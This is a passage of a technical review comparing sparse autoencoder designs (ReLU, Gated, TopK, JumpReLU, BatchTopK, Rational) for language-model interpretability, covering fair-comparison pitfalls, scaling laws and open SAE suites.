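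A gap between two curves can be read vertically, as lower error at the same L0, or horizontally, as fewer active latents at the same error. The horizontal reading often sounds more impressive, because the curves flatten as L0 grows. On the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, doubling a Gated SAE's L0 from 32 to 63 lowered delta loss only from 0.106 to 0.066. Another autoencoder that reached 0.066 at an L0 of 32 could therefore be described as having 0.04 lower delta loss or as needing about half as many active latents.

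SAEs with a sparsity penalty rarely reach a chosen L0 exactly. To compare them with TopK at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes. Suppose two ReLU SAEs have errors of 0.20 at an L0 of 100 and 0.14 at an L0 of 200. On a log scale, 128 lies 36% of the way from 100 to 200, so the estimated error is 0.20 × (0.14/0.20)^0.36, or about 0.176. Linear interpolation on ordinary axes would give 0.183.

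Training to a target L0 makes interpolation unnecessary. *SynthSAEBench* does this for both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, and trains five SAEs from different random seeds at each L0. The repeats are needed to tell whether a gap between designs is larger than the variation between runs.

For *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and accepted that designs with a penalty would sometimes miss these targets. They advise anyone who proposes a new design to train it and its baselines across L0 values from 20 to 200. Many other quality measures change with L0, so a test at one value might favor a design merely because it is denser or sparser than its rival.

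When a curve is drawn only through each design's best SAEs, a design with more runs will tend to get a better curve, even if the design is no better.

### What has to match

A wider dictionary gives lower error at the same L0, whatever the activation function. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible input, and so would explain nothing. The effect is also large at ordinary widths. The formula they fitted to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs gives 0.42 for k = 32 with 131,072 latents, and 0.36 with about a million. Doubling k to 64 at the smaller width gives 0.37, so here increasing the width eightfold reduces error slightly more than doubling the number of active latents.

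Two autoencoders cannot match in both width and training compute if one needs more compute per step. To offset the Gated design's extra decoder pass, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with 131,072 latents to ReLU SAEs with 196,608. The larger dictionary should help the ReLU SAEs, so a win for the Gated SAEs is more convincing.

That argument holds only if the extra latents are alive. On the residual stream at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, between 1% and 3% of the ReLU SAEs' latents were alive, compared with 29% to 34% of the Gated SAEs' latents. So although the ReLU SAEs were nominally wider, they had at most 6,000 live latents, while the Gated SAEs had at least 37,000. The comparison at this layer reflects how well each recipe prevented dead latents more than it reflects the difference between the activation functions. A plot of L0 against loss doesn't show how many latents are alive,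 so the share of live latents should be reported alongside it.

Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the dictionary size. An SAE eight times as wide would need about 3.9 times as many tokens, so training all SAEs on the same number of tokens leaves the wider ones further from convergence. Karvonen and colleagues controlled for data by training every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, but their 65,000-latent SAEs used about 16 times the compute of their 4,000-latent ones.

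An equal training budget can also be unfair to a design that learns slowly. If the original JumpReLU method needs about a billion tokens before its L0 falls, a 500-million-token benchmark partly measures how quickly it learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this by training every SAE in the JumpReLU paper to convergence.

Training both autoencoders at the same learning rate can also favour one of them. Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead latents varied widely with the learning rate in SAEs without mean-centring but stayed low in SAEs with it. A comparison at a single rate could therefore make centring look almost unnecessary or essential, depending on the rate.

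Karvonen and colleagues exclude beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens because some published SAEs never trained on them. The beginning-of-text token can distort the results badly. Suppose each sequence has 128 tokens, and this token's activation has length 30 while the others have length 1. Its squared length is then 900, compared with a total of 127 for the others, so one easily copied vector supplies almost nine tenths of the variance. An SAE that reproduced only this token would have a normalised error of just over 0.1. The distortion would be much smaller in sequences of 1,024 tokens, so SAEs should also be compared at the same sequence length.

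When a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule at inference, a BatchTopK SAE's average L0 is no longer exactly k. Comparisons should therefore plot the L0 measured under the rule that users will run. A fair test would also try pruning the small activations of ReLU baselines after training.

### Differences in scale between layers and models

The same λ can have different effects at two layers because their activations differ in length. Suppose one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's but otherwise identical. The squared error is then 100 times as large, the L1 penalty ten times as large, and the L0 penalty unchanged. For the two SAEs to be equivalent, λ has to be ten times as large under an L1 penalty and 100 times as large under an L0 penalty. JumpReLU thresholds and bandwidths also have to be ten times as large.

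Researchers usually remove this difference by multiplying the whole dataset by one constant. Both JumpReLU recipes do this, and Anthropic says a sparsity weight should then mean the same thing for models of different sizes. After training, Karvonen and colleagues incorporate the constant into the SAE's weights, so the finished SAE accepts the original activations.

Scaling makes λ easier to reuse, but two SAEs trained with the same λ can still differ in L0, so matching λ is not enough for a fair comparison. In their ReLU runs on Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the loss for activation length. With λ = 0.00003 and the same learning rate, L0 was still 25 on the residual stream at layer 6 and 81 on the MLP output at layer 13.

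A more drastic option is to normalise every input separately. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation vector the average of its own entries and rescale the vector to length one, before encoding and before measuring the error. Every token then counts equally, however long its activation was. This can greatly change the reported error. Suppose one token's activation has length 10 and an error of length 1, and another's has length 1 and an error of length 0.8. The total squared error divided by the total squared length is 1.64/101, or 1.6%. If each token is normalised first, the reported error is the average of 1% and 64%, or 32.5%, even though each token's relative error is unchanged. Errors from two papers therefore can't be compared unless both normalised their inputs in the same way.

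Per-input normalisation also changes what the SAE learns. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that it cut the share of dead latents from around 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer known biological concepts than without normalisation.

When models differ in size, L0 needs to be judged relative to the number of dimensions in each model's activations. Principal component analysis can serve as a reference point. Karvonen and colleagues treat its components as latents, which gives perfect reconstruction at an L0 about equal to the number of dimensions. An L0 of 640 is 28% of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B but 83% of the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. At that L0, an SAE on Pythia-160M would have little advantage over a simple rotation of the data.

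### Description length

The problem with width is that a curve charges for each active latent and charges nothing for the size of the dictionary it came from. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put both costs in bits. They imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender must transmit which latent it is and what value it has. This gives an approximate upper bound on the message length:

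$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

D is the number of latents, and B is the number of bits needed for one value. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activation numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two bracketed terms that the formula adds. The formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits. This is more than the SAE needs, so their point still holds, but by a smaller margin. The SAE's description is also lossy, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

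A wider dictionary adds little to the description length. Going from 131,072 latents to about a million adds 3 bits per active latent, or 96 bits at k = 32. With 7-bit values, the smaller dictionary could use those 96 bits for four more active latents. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 0.41 for the smaller SAE with those four extra latents, compared with 0.36 for the larger one. By this measure, most of the gain from width remains after counting the extra bits. However, the measure treats the decoder as a fixed number of bits that becomes negligible as the data grows, which leaves out the work a person would have to do to interpret a million latents.

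Description length and L0 can also give different answers about whether to split a feature. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can use one latent for each, with an L0 of 0.2. It can also use three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", which lowers L0 to 0.19 because at most one latent is on at a time. The reconstruction is the same. Sending which latents are on takes 0.94 bits per token with two latents and 0.95 with three, so the two-latent version has a slightly shorter description length. If A and B instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the three-latent version needs only 0.60 bits, so splitting gives the shorter description length. L0 is lower with splitting in both cases.

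Ayonrinde and colleagues choose an SAE by message length. They fix the largest acceptable error and train a set of SAEs that meet it. They then round the latent values as coarsely as the error allows, compute the message length from how often each latent takes each value, and keep the SAE with the shortest message. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, the narrow and dense ones learned small fragments, and the SAE with the shortest message learned latents that looked like pen strokes. The method requires a full sweep of widths and sparsities, which they did not run on a language model.

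### Judging the dictionary without its encoder

All the measures so far score the encoder and the decoder together. The search with which Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested decoders alone looks for the best sparse combination of decoder directions for each input:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \lVert x-W_{dec}\,\alpha\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\alpha\rVert_0\le k$$

Solving this exactly is impractical with hundreds of thousands of latents, so they used an approximate method called gradient pursuit. It picks the direction that best matches the remaining error, adjusts the values of all the latents picked so far, and repeats until it has k latents.

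The four-latent example from the beginning shows how the search works. For the input (3, 1), the encoder with a threshold switched on latents 1 and 2, and the squared error was 0.52. The search starts with latent 1, whose direction (1, 0) matches the input best, and gives it the value 3. The remaining error is (0, 1), which is the direction of latent 4. The search gives latent 4 the value 1, and the two latents together reproduce the input exactly.

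Because k is a setting of the search, the method can also produce a whole curve from one trained dictionary without retraining. The distance between that curve and the SAE's ordinary results measures how much the encoder loses. On the one-layer model GELU-1L, the loss was smaller for Gated SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. The shrinkage test by Gao and colleagues was a milder version of the same idea.

Scoring a dictionary by search can be too generous, because the search may use combinations that no simple encoder could find. In the example, it chose latents 1 and 4 over the equally exact pair 1 and 2 only because it picks greedily. Bricken and colleagues had similar concerns about stronger algorithms when they chose SAEs, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues left the question open.

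## How do the designs rank across layers and models?

On sparsity-fidelity curves, the designs rank roughly in order of publication. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty come last, ProLU does somewhat better, Gated and TopK SAEs do better still, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK share the top. The lower half of this order is well supported. The order at the top is uncertain, because the gaps are small and the best design changes with the model and the measure. The main comparisons all date from 2024, and in each one the inventors of a design tested it against rival designs.

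### Gated against ReLU

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and ReLU SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. They gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to match the training compute of the Gated ones. At the same L0, the Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss on GELU-1L, at all 15 sites in Pythia-2.8B, and at every MLP and residual stream site but one in Gemma-7B. The exception is probably the MLP output of layer 27, where a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.1% of the loss and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1%. At most 6% of the latents were alive in either SAE, so this result is weak evidence about the activation functions.

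Their main finding was that Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same fidelity. This can be checked against the full results for Gemma-7B. Each row below pairs a Gated SAE with a ReLU SAE that recovered almost the same share of the loss.

| Site in Gemma-7B | Loss recovered by both | L0, Gated | L0, ReLU | ReLU latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | about 98% | 4.3 | 25.4 | 39% |
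| Residual stream, layer 20 | about 97% | 12.3 | 27.8 | 88% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | about 87.5% | 24.4 | 56.8 | 97% |
| Attention output, layer 6 | about 85.5% | 16.4 | 54.6 | 99.7% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | about 86% | 14.8 | 32.6 | 95% |

At layer 20, the ReLU SAEs needed 2.2 to 2.3 times as many active latents at all three sites, and the ratio was larger at layer 6. The headline figure of "about half" is therefore a fair summary for the middle of the network but understates the difference in the early layers. Dead latents may explain the larger ratio at layer 6 for the residual stream, where most of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead, but not for the attention output, where nearly all were alive.

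### TopK against ReLU, ProLU and Gated

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues compared four designs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. When the team put reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents back into the language model, TopK did better than the other three designs.

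Gated ranks differently on squared error than on the increase in the language model's loss because SAEs with the same squared error can raise the loss by different amounts. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs with the same squared error, so a ranking by squared error alone would underrate TopK.

At a fixed L0 of 128, adding latents also lowered the error of TopK SAEs faster than that of ReLU SAEs, so comparing small dictionaries understates the difference at the sizes that large models need. Dead latents may explain some of the widening gap, since they become more common as dictionaries grow.

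Gao and colleagues also measured how the designs affect the loss of GPT-4, by far the largest model in any of these comparisons. They report qualitatively similar results wherever they ran an experiment on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

### JumpReLU against Gated and TopK

In their July 2024 JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They used the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31, with five or six sparsity levels for each design at each site. At any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs had lower delta loss than Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. The pattern was similar across the three sites.

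The baselines were reasonably strong, since the TopK SAEs used AuxK and the Gated SAEs included the variant with the norm-weighted L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU only a mild improvement, and they argued for it partly because it was more efficient to train.

The study had no ReLU or ProLU baseline. The team left out ProLU because Gao and colleagues had already found it weaker than Gated and TopK, so its low ranking is based mostly on that earlier work. The study also covered only one language model. Preliminary runs on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but the team did not publish them and asked others to replicate the comparison elsewhere.

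### BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU

Later in 2024, Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. They set k to 16, 32 and 64, and chose JumpReLU sparsity weights to give about the same L0 values.

BatchTopK beat TopK on both models, with few exceptions. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower squared error and lower delta loss than JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every level, but lower delta loss only at k = 16. At k = 32 and k = 64, JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less.

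Bussmann and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Neither design is trained on the language model's predictions, so the result may depend on which directions each dictionary learned. As in the GPT-2 comparison of TopK and Gated, the top designs are close enough that their order depends on the measure.

### Why the studies might disagree

None of the four studies contradicts the finding that a design with a threshold or a fixed budget beats a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Their set-ups differ too much to settle the smaller gaps between designs.

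| New design | Model | Latents | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Gemma-7B | 131,072 (ReLU: 196,608) | 1,024 |
| TopK | GPT-2 small | 32,768 and 131,072 | 64 |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 1,024 |
| BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 128 |

Training length is the most obvious possible source of bias in the comparison between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Bussmann and colleagues trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what the JumpReLU paper used, and with the original narrow bandwidth of 0.001. One practitioner found that L0 hardly fell during roughly the first billion tokens with that recipe. If the thresholds were still moving when training stopped, the comparison understates JumpReLU's performance, which makes its lower delta loss on Gemma 2 2B more impressive.

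Sequence length affects the average reconstruction error because the first tokens of a text are easier to reconstruct. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, measured the error at each token position with JumpReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. On the attention output it was flat after about 100 tokens, on the MLP output it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly, and on the residual stream it levelled off only gradually. These easy positions make up a much larger share of a 64-token sequence than of a 1,024-token one.

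This lowers the reported errors and could also affect the ranking. Easy tokens need few latents, so short sequences would favor JumpReLU and BatchTopK over TopK, because they can use fewer latents on easy tokens and more on hard ones. The beginning-of-text token alone can't explain much of the gain, though. If a BatchTopK SAE with k = 32 uses one latent there instead of 32, it frees 31 latents in a 128-token sequence, or about a quarter of a latent for each other token. None of the four studies varied the sequence length to test whether it changes the ranking.

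Gao and colleagues also normalised each input separately, while the JumpReLU paper used one constant for the whole dataset. With a single constant, long vectors keep most of the weight in the error, and BatchTopK tends to favour those vectors.

### How the error scales with width and k

The size of the dictionary can matter more than the activation function. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted one formula to their normalised errors. With M latents, k of them active, it is

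$$E(M,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln M-0.042\ln k\,\ln M}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on the dictionary size M, so it sets a minimum error that a larger dictionary can't reduce. The fit was substantially worse without this second term. The next table gives the errors that the formula predicts.

| k | 131,072 latents | 1 million | 16 million | Floor |
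|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

At k = 32 and 16 million latents, the floor accounts for two thirds of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, which a dictionary can barely compress. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

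Because of the product term, −0.042 ln k ln M, extra latents help more when more of them can be active. Doubling the dictionary lowers the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and by about 14% at k = 128. A gap measured at one width and L0 therefore can't be assumed to stay the same at others.

Widening an SAE also takes more compute, because the number of tokens needed to converge grows with the number of latents M (as about M^0.65 on GPT-4 and M^0.6 on GPT-2 small) and the compute per token grows roughly in proportion to M. Going from 131,072 latents to 16 million, a factor of 128, would then take about 3,000 times as much compute to reduce the error from 0.42 to 0.30 at k = 32. The largest learning rate that still converged shrank as 1/√M.

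The trend in tokens can't continue forever because, as Gao and colleagues note, the training signal per latent would eventually approach zero. At 128 times the width, there would be less than a fifth as many tokens per latent. They trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up but differ in size. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary of 131,072 latents is therefore less adequate for a large model than for GPT-2 small, and a ranking of designs obtained with it on one may not hold on the other.

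### Depth

The Gemma-7B tables show how strongly the results can depend on the layer. They cover the residual stream SAEs from the Gated study with an L0 closest to 15.

| Layer | L0, Gated | Delta loss, Gated | L0, ReLU | Delta loss, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3 | 0.09 | 18.1 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 13.1 | 0.21 | 14.3 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 12.3 | 0.49 | 13.8 | 1.08 |
| 27 | 17.3 | 1.82 | 27.6 | 5.25 |

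The designs rank in the same order at every layer, but the Gated SAE's delta loss rises twentyfold from layer 6 to layer 27. It rises by 0.40 between layers 6 and 20, while the gap between the two designs at layer 6 is 0.55. The rise at layer 27, the last layer, is partly due to dead latents, which were far more common there in both designs. An average of delta loss over layers would mostly reflect the final ones.

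Four layers are too few to show the shape of the trend. The suites that cover every layer of a model are better for this, but each uses only one activation function.

### What the multi-layer suites show

Gemma Scope, published in August 2024, was the first of these large-scale suites. Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on the residual stream of three layers of the 27B model. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They released over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels, and the project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

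They chose JumpReLU because it had a slight lead in the earlier comparison. The same bandwidth and learning rate worked for every layer, site and model, which is good evidence that the recipe transfers when the activations are first scaled to a common size. The suite includes no other designs, so it gives no evidence that JumpReLU would beat them at each of those places.

Delta loss was always higher for the residual stream than for the attention and MLP outputs, while the normalised squared error was about the same at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because one attention block or MLP usually adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error in the total. An error in the residual stream itself affects everything that later layers receive from earlier ones.

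Among the types of text they tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs' training data was mostly English. They also put SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into its instruction-tuned version. These raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained directly on the instruction-tuned model, though they compared less favourably on squared error. A ranking measured on a base model may therefore carry over to its chat version, at least on delta loss.

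Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most layers have two widths (about 16,000 and 256,000 latents) and two target L0 values (10 and 100). Only four layers per model, between 25% and 85% of the way through, have more widths and targets. McDougall and colleagues again found the highest delta loss on the residual stream and similar squared errors across sites. They published a sparsity-fidelity plot for the 1B model.

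The JumpReLU SAEs in the 2026 suite by He and colleagues for the Qwen3 models have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values of 80 and 160. On Qwen3-1.7B, the residual stream and MLP SAEs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, clearly less well in layers 2 to 4, and then increasingly well towards the last layer. This is nearly the opposite of the trend in Gemma-7B. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly.

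Attention outputs also preserved performance worst, whereas in both Gemma suites they did better than the residual stream. He et al. suggest that attention activations depend more on context. The way performance was measured may be a simpler explanation. He et al. describe their version of delta loss as the extent to which the model recovers its original performance, without giving a formula. If it is a share of the loss caused by zeroing the site, attention would score badly because zeroing it barely changes the loss, as with some attention outputs on Gemma-7B. The suites also take attention activations at different points, before the block's final linear step in Gemma and after it in Qwen3.

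The Qwen3 results partly conflict with the scaling laws. On attention outputs, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0, and at layer 2 they explained unusually little of the variance. He and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specialised ones. Undertraining may also be a cause, since the GPT-4 trend implies that a dictionary four times as wide needs about 2.5 times as many tokens, and the suite used 5 billion for both sizes.

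On Qwen3-4B, the squared error results were weakest for the MLP output of the middle layers. For Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues released residual stream SAEs for layers 0 to 8 only, without a full evaluation.

### Why the suites cannot rank the designs

He and colleagues list five open suites, including Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope, for the base versions of Qwen models.

| Suite | Activation function | Sites | Latents at each layer |
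|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | TopK | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000, and 65,000 (2B) or 131,000 (9B) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 or 256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Qwen3 suite | JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000, and 65,000 (1.7B) |

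A TopK suite on Llama and a JumpReLU suite on Gemma differ in language model, training text and widths as well as activation function, so we can't tell from their published errors which function is better. Some suites also have too few L0s or widths to plot a curve. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) left Llama Scope out of its experiments on L0 and width because that suite has one L0 and two widths per layer.

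### What remains untested on the largest models

The largest open model in the four head-to-head comparisons is Gemma 2 9B, where only Gated, TopK and JumpReLU were compared. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were compared on models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters. The GPT-4 comparison by Gao and colleagues predates the use of JumpReLU and BatchTopK in SAEs for language models, and outsiders can't repeat it because GPT-4's activations are not public. Gemma 3 27B has a full set of JumpReLU SAEs, but no TopK, BatchTopK or Gated SAEs trained on the same data to compare them with.

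The missing experiments include comparisons on mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters, and on multimodal models. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested testing whether the Gated SAE's advantage holds on both. Qwen-Scope includes mixture-of-experts models, but only with TopK SAEs.

The Google DeepMind team that developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs is best placed to do this work but may not do it. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues on that team wrote that they were less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on practical problems.

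Recent comparisons have not used larger models either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tests a new method against BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer that Bussmann and colleagues used two years earlier. Its BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines trained on 50 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs at that layer had trained on at least 4 billion, so the designs were not compared on equal amounts of training data.

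## Can the activation function itself be learned or adapt to the input?

In earlier designs, researchers chose the shape of the activation function in advance, and training adjusted at most a threshold and a scale for each latent. Three designs from 2026 relax these limits. The Rational SAE learns the shape, the sparsemax SAE computes a new threshold for each input, and the Sign-Aware Gated SAE lets latents take negative values. All three improve on at least one older design, though the comparison is often with a weak version of it.

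### A curve learned from data

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the fixed function with a ratio of two polynomials and set any negative output to zero:

$$f_i = C_{out}\,\max\!\big(0,\ r(\pi_i/C_{in})\big),\qquad r(t)=\frac{a_0+a_1t+\dots+a_9t^9}{1+|b_1||t|+\dots+|b_8||t|^8}$$

A ratio of polynomials can go to infinity where its denominator reaches zero. The absolute values prevent this by keeping the denominator at 1 or above. All latents share the same curve, so the 18 coefficients and two scales add only 20 numbers to an SAE with millions of weights. The function has no threshold to train, and a latent is on wherever the numerator is positive.

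A simpler curve of the same kind shows what this can do. With both scales set to 1, take

$$r(t)=\frac{10t+50t^2+100t^3}{1+100t^2}$$

The curve is negative for every t below zero, climbs steeply to 0.8 at t = 0.1, and then approaches t + 0.5. In the four-latent example from the beginning, lowering every encoder bias by 0.5 removed the false positives but cut the correct latent from 3.0 to 2.5. The curve raises 2.5 to 3.04 and leaves the other three latents at zero, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.001. A single curve is enough here because the shift was the same for every latent. Latents in a real SAE shrink by different amounts, and a shared curve can only correct the shrinkage they have in common.

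Polynomials can also take unwanted values far from the region of interest. In one run, the polynomial became positive again for strongly negative scores and activated almost every latent, even though the smoothed count of active latents in the training loss still matched its target. Yin and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this.

### Upgrading a trained SAE

The method starts from an existing SAE, the teacher, and has two steps. In the first, Yin and colleagues copy the teacher's weights and choose coefficients that reproduce its activation function. The match is exact for a ReLU teacher, because r(t) = t clamped at zero is a ReLU.

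A JumpReLU teacher has a different threshold for each latent, which one shared curve can't represent directly. Yin and colleagues therefore divide each latent's encoder row and bias by its threshold, then subtract 1 from the bias and multiply the decoder direction by the threshold. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 2 gets a new score of 2/0.5 − 1 = 3. The shared function adds 1 to give 4, and the decoder direction, now half as long, brings the contribution back to 2. Every latent now needs the same function, v + 1 for positive v and zero otherwise, which a curve like the one above can approximate. For a TopK teacher, they use one threshold for all latents, the average of the kth largest score. They then freeze the encoder and decoder and briefly fit the 20 numbers, which brings the copy's reconstruction error within 1% to 3% of the teacher's.

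The second step trains all the weights together for 10,000 iterations. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty for departing from a target L0, and an AuxK-style term revives dead latents. The run uses 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the teacher's training data, and takes roughly 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card for Gemma 2 2B. Matching the teacher's L0 closely can take up to three more runs.

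### What the theorems guarantee

Every ReLU SAE is also a Rational SAE, so the best Rational SAE can't have a higher error than the best ReLU SAE at the same L0. This guarantee covers only the best possible SAEs, which training may not find.

For JumpReLU and TopK, Yin and colleagues prove under some assumptions that some Rational SAE with the same decoder and average L0, written k, lowers the squared error by at least gk compared with JumpReLU and by at least gk − c√k compared with TopK (up to an arbitrarily small amount). The constants g and c depend on the SAE. The c√k term comes from replacing TopK's fixed number of active latents per token with a threshold, so the result guarantees an improvement over TopK only when k is large enough.

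For stability, the theorem assumes that active values stay bounded, that small changes to them don't add up to a large change in the reconstruction, and, for TopK, that the number of latents above a common threshold doesn't vary too much between tokens. It also assumes that some error remains along the directions of active latents, and that a latent's score predicts part of this error. For example, if latents with a score of 1 are on average 0.2 too small and those with a score of 3 are 0.1 too large, a curve can correct both. A curve can't correct error that the scores don't predict. The second assumption therefore comes close to assuming the improvement that the theorem proves, and whether trained SAEs have such errors is an empirical question.

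The proof for JumpReLU also uses a function unlike the trained ones. It scales the encoder rows by very different factors, so that each latent's scores fall in their own interval and one function can treat each latent separately. Such a function could require polynomials of very high degree. The experiments used degrees 9 and 8, and in one check degrees 3 and 2 gave results within 1% of those.

The gains that Yin and colleagues report grow with L0 only in relative terms, whereas the theorem anticipates growth in the absolute fall in error. For ReLU teachers with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, the absolute fall was between 0.0090 and 0.0097 at every L0 from 44 to 336. For TopK teachers of that size, it was between 0.0002 and 0.0006. The relative gain rises because denser teachers have less error to begin with, as Yin and colleagues also note.

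### How much does the learned curve add?

Fine-tuning alone might improve a teacher, so Yin and colleagues ran a control with the same data, loss and number of steps, but with the curve frozen after the first step. The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, for three SAEBench teachers with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

| Teacher | L0 of teacher | Teacher | Curve frozen | Curve trained |
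|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the ReLU teacher, 93% of the improvement came from training the curve, which started as a plain ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero. JumpReLU and ProLU build in the same correction by hand. This is good independent evidence for the jump, because nothing in the set-up required one.

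These results are weaker evidence for the Rational SAE as a new design. At an L0 of about 80, the upgrade cut the ReLU teacher's error from 3.04 to 2.12, but an ordinary TopK SAE had an error of 1.91. JumpReLU and TopK teachers improved by only 2% and 5% in the table above, which suggests that their scores predict little of their remaining error. The upgrade looks most useful for someone who has a ReLU SAE and wants to keep its dictionary.

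The largest error reductions in the paper's main results also come from very dense SAEs. The error fell by 75% for a ReLU teacher with an L0 of 501 on Pythia-160M and by 69% for one with an L0 of 1,272 on Gemma 2 2B. Both L0 values are more than half the number of dimensions in the respective model's activations. For a ReLU teacher with an L0 of 51 on GPT-2 small, the error fell by 3%, although delta loss fell from 0.142 to 0.101.

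On Pythia-160M, the upgrade lowered the error of 47 of the 51 teachers. Across three metrics (error, delta loss and loss recovered), it did worse than the teacher in 11 of 153 comparisons, all at an L0 of 40 or less. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the error of all 18 ReLU teachers and 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK teachers.

### A cut-off that depends on the input

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* uses sparsemax, a function that turns a list of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1:

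$$f_i = \max(\pi_i-\tau,\ 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i f_i = 1$$

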